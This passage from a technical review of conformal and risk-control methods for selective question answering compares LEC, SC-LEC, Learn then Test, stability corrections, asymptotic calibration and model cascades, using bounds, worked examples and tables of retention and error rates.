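Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, replaces the missing property with stability. Fit one threshold to the n calibration answers, and another to those answers plus the new one. If the expected loss with the first threshold is at most β higher than with the second, and the second keeps the expected loss at or below α − β, then the first keeps it at or below α. (The loss here is LEC's plus α, so that it lies between 0 and 1.)

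For selective answering, Angelopoulos measures stability by removing one answer at a time and counting how many places in the ranking the threshold moves. If K is the largest such move, then

$$\beta = \frac{2\max(\alpha,\,1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}[K]}{n+1}.$$

With α = 0.10 and 1,000 calibration answers, an average K of 3 gives a β of about 0.005. K is small when the score ranks answers well, because the running error rate crosses the limit quickly and does not cross back. If the error rate stays close to the limit, removing one answer can move the threshold a long way.

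In a test on ImageNet with 1,000 calibration images and a 90 percent accuracy target, Angelopoulos estimated β at 0.006. Accuracy among the accepted images averaged slightly below 90 percent without the correction and slightly above 90 percent with it. *Learn then Test* accepted fewer images at δ = 0.10, and its results varied more. In LEC's terms, the correction means allowing about six fewer errors than αm, or 64 instead of 70 among 700 accepted answers.

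The estimate of β comes from resampling the calibration data, and nobody has proved that it is accurate enough for a finite-sample guarantee. The result for selective classification also has a gap, because it adds β directly to the error rate among accepted answers, while the theorem limits the expected loss. As Wang, Ye and colleagues point out, if the filter accepts a share r of answers, an excess of β in the expected loss allows an excess of β/r in the error rate. With β = 0.006 and 20 percent of answers accepted, that is 3 percentage points.

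*Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* avoids estimating stability by restricting the search to a preset grid. For G thresholds and losses between 0 and 1, the expected loss exceeds the target by at most

$$D = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2G)}{2n}} + \frac{1}{2\sqrt{2n\ln(2G)}}.$$

This covers LEC's rule if the operator fixes the grid beforehand. With 100 thresholds and 1,000 calibration answers, D is 0.056. At 70 percent retention, a 10 percent limit then guarantees only 18 percent, and only 12.5 percent with 10,000 calibration answers. The paper proves that the excess can be of this order, but the proof allows losses at different thresholds to be unrelated. Neighbouring thresholds of a filter accept nearly the same answers, so the real excess is probably much smaller.

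### SC-LEC: a repair that gives up the advantage

Wang, Ye and colleagues repair LEC by limiting how far it can search. Their method, SC-LEC (stability-compensated linear expectation control), starts from an anchor, a threshold that a separate labelled sample has shown to be safe by a positive margin η, meaning that the expected loss there is at most −η. The final calibration can then loosen the threshold by at most h calibration scores.

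The limit on h comes from a worst-case count. By symmetry, the chance that a new answer's score falls among the extra h places is at most h/(n + 1). Even if every answer there is wrong, each adds at most 1 − α to the loss. Apart from a small term for calibrations in which the anchor itself fails, the expected loss therefore stays at or below zero if

$$h \le \frac{(n+1)\,\eta}{1-\alpha}.$$

On CommonsenseQA with Qwen2.5-32B and a 20 percent limit, the typical margin was 0.0816 and the calibration set had 2,738 answers, which together allow 279 extra places. Retention rose from 67 percent at the anchor to 78 percent. A second version of SC-LEC, built on Angelopoulos's stability argument, reached 74 percent. But the model got only 16 percent of all questions wrong, so it could have answered them all and still met the limit. The worst-case count is very pessimistic here, since only 23 percent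 of the newly accepted answers were wrong.

The method guarantees, with probability at least 1 − δ over the sample used to certify the anchor, that the error rate averaged over final calibrations is at most α. The error rate at a particular final threshold can still exceed α.

*Learn then Test* gives the stronger guarantee, which applies to the threshold actually deployed. Wang, Ye and colleagues used it to test 20 preset thresholds, with the exact binomial test and a Bonferroni correction, and it accepted more answers than SC-LEC in 51 of the 60 settings. In three settings, neither method accepted any answers. In the other six, all on the school science benchmark ARC-Challenge, both accepted more than 99.5 percent of answers, and SC-LEC accepted at most 0.25 percentage points more. These counts were the same whether *Learn then Test* used all of SC-LEC's labels or only the final calibration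 set.

The table gives retention for Qwen2.5-32B, with the error rate among accepted answers in brackets.

| Benchmark and limit | LEC | *Learn then Test*, same labels as LEC | *Learn then Test*, same labels as SC-LEC | SC-LEC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA, 10% | 84.6% (9.9%) | 76.8% (7.6%) | 79.3% (8.1%) | 58.0% (3.6%) |
| TriviaQA, 10% | 38.7% (10.2%) | 19.1% (7.1%) | 29.2% (7.6%) | 0% |
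| TriviaQA, 20% | 63.8% (20.2%) | 55.9% (16.1%) | 57.7% (16.9%) | 39.0% (10.4%) |

SC-LEC performs poorly when few answers are safe, because the margin η shrinks with retention as well as with the distance from the error limit. At a 20 percent limit, an anchor that accepts 5 percent of answers has a margin of at most 0.01, even if all of those answers are correct. For Qwen2.5-7B on TriviaQA at that limit, SC-LEC found an anchor in only 2 of 100 splits and accepted 0.4 percent of answers on average. *Learn then Test* accepted 26 percent with fewer labels, so the poor result was due more to the method than to the model.

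LEC still retained the most in all three rows, and its lead over *Learn then Test* with the same labels was largest on TriviaQA at 10 percent, where safe answers are scarce. An operator would most like to use LEC in that situation, but its lack of a proof also matters most there.

### A promise for ever larger calibration sets

Some guarantees hold only in the limit of infinite calibration data. Lin and Dong (2026), in *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering*, prove that their method's averaged error rate ends up at or below α as the calibration set grows, provided that the share of accepted answers doesn't shrink to zero. The theorem doesn't bound the error rate for a calibration set of finite size, such as 1,000 answers.

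Their rule uses LEC's loss with a slightly smaller safety margin, 1 − α instead of 1, and requires every stricter threshold to pass too. This removes the isolated thresholds that can pass by luck in a full scan, but the strictest threshold usually accepts too few answers to pass, as with Equation 14 in the COIN papers. At α = 0.15, the losses must add up to about −0.85, and a right answer contributes only −0.15. Unless at least six answers tie for the lowest score, the method as written withholds every answer, however large the calibration set, and the condition about accepted answers is not met.

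Lin and Dong nevertheless report accepting about 7 percentage points more answers than Clopper–Pearson on both CoQA, a set of conversational questions, and the medical exam benchmark MedMCQA. Their code must therefore differ from the printed rule, at least for scores that rarely tie. Without the requirement on stricter thresholds, their rule differs from LEC's by 0.15 of an error, so it is also hard to explain why they report that it exceeded the limit in 65 percent of splits on CoQA, while LEC did so in about 25 percent. These experiments are not a good reason to choose the method. Starting the search at a preset threshold would make the rule usable, but the binomial test is then just as easy to use and gives a guarantee for the sample the operator actually has.

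### Passing withheld questions to a second model

An operator can, instead of weakening the guarantee, send withheld questions to another model, usually in a cascade. A cheap model answers first, a stronger one answers when the first is too uncertain, and the system withholds an answer only if both are too uncertain. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2025) uses such a cascade for models that judge other models' outputs, and bounds how often the accepted judgements disagree with people's using the Clopper–Pearson method.

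The bound has to cover the whole cascade, because each model can stay within the error limit on its own while the combined system exceeds it. Suppose the limit is 10 percent and there are 1,000 questions. On its own, the cheap model accepts 300 answers, all to easy questions, and gets 27 wrong (9 percent). On its own, the strong model accepts 500 answers and gets 43 wrong (8.6 percent), with 3 errors on the same 300 easy questions and 40 on 200 hard ones. In the cascade, the cheap model answers the easy questions and the strong model answers only the hard ones, so the system accepts 500 answers with 27 + 40 = 67 errors, or 13.4 percent.

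Wang, Aniri and colleagues saw this effect on CommonsenseQA when they passed questions from Qwen2.5-3B or Qwen2.5-7B to Llama-3.1-8B. The system's error rate exceeded the limit when they set each model's threshold separately with LEC. When they chose the two thresholds together, counting errors over all the answers the system accepted, the average error rate stayed within the limit. The proof for the joint version contains the same mistaken step as the proof for one model.

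Wang, Ye and colleagues give a similar warning about SC-LEC. In their test, the guarantee covered only the questions Qwen2.5-7B answered. That model answered about two thirds of CommonsenseQA questions with an 8 percent error rate, and Qwen2.5-32B answered the rest. The whole system's error rate was 16.1 percent.

For a fixed pair of thresholds, a cascade acts as a single filter: it shows at most one answer to each question, and that answer is right or wrong. The binomial bound therefore applies to the system's total counts, and the operator can run fixed-sequence testing on a preset list of threshold pairs, from strict to loose. The operator can also calibrate the two thresholds separately, by fixing the first and then calibrating the second on fresh questions that the first model has passed to the second. If each calibration has a failure probability of at most δ/2, both models' error rates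 are within the limit with probability at least 1 − δ. The total error rate is then also within the limit, because it is a weighted average of the two.

Cascades may do more to reduce cost than to increase the number of correct answers. At a 5 percent error limit on CommonsenseQA, Qwen2.5-3B alone gave 965 accepted correct answers, Llama-3.1-8B alone gave 1,579, and the two together gave 1,610. The cascade gave only 31 more than Llama alone, but the smaller Qwen model supplied about half of the accepted answers.

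### Choosing by the promise

For a live system, the easiest way to accept more answers is to keep the exact bound and fixed-sequence testing and raise δ before calibrating. Even at δ = 0.20, the operator has a stated limit on how often calibration may fail, which LEC doesn't provide. Conformal alignment is better when questions arrive in large batches and a guarantee that holds on average is enough. In the table, r is retention and D is the excess for a preset grid.

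| Method | Promise | Main assumptions | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact bound with a fixed sequence | The deployed threshold's selective risk is at most α in at least 1 − δ of calibrations | Independent draws from one source; thresholds and order fixed in advance | Accepts fewer answers at small δ; one unlucky count can end the search |
| Conformal alignment | The expected share of errors in a batch is at most α | Calibration and new answers are exchangeable | Must wait for the batch; weak promise for small batches |
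| LEC, full scan | Aims at an averaged error rate of α, but the proof fails | Exchangeability, which is not sufficient | No valid guarantee; least reliable when it accepts little |
| LEC's rule on a preset grid | The averaged error rate is at most α + D/r | Independent draws; grid fixed in advance | D/r is large unless the calibration set is very large |
| Stability correction (Angelopoulos) | The expected loss is at most α, so the averaged error rate is too | Exchangeability and a valid limit on β | The practical estimate of β has no finite-sample guarantee |
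| SC-LEC | With probability at least 1 − δ over the anchor's data, the averaged error rate is at most α | Independent draws and a safe anchor with a margin | Extra labels; usually accepts fewer answers than *Learn then Test* |
| Asymptotic calibration (Lin and Dong) | The averaged error rate is at most α in the limit of infinite data | Independent draws; retention stays above zero | No promise for a real sample; the printed rule usually accepts nothing |
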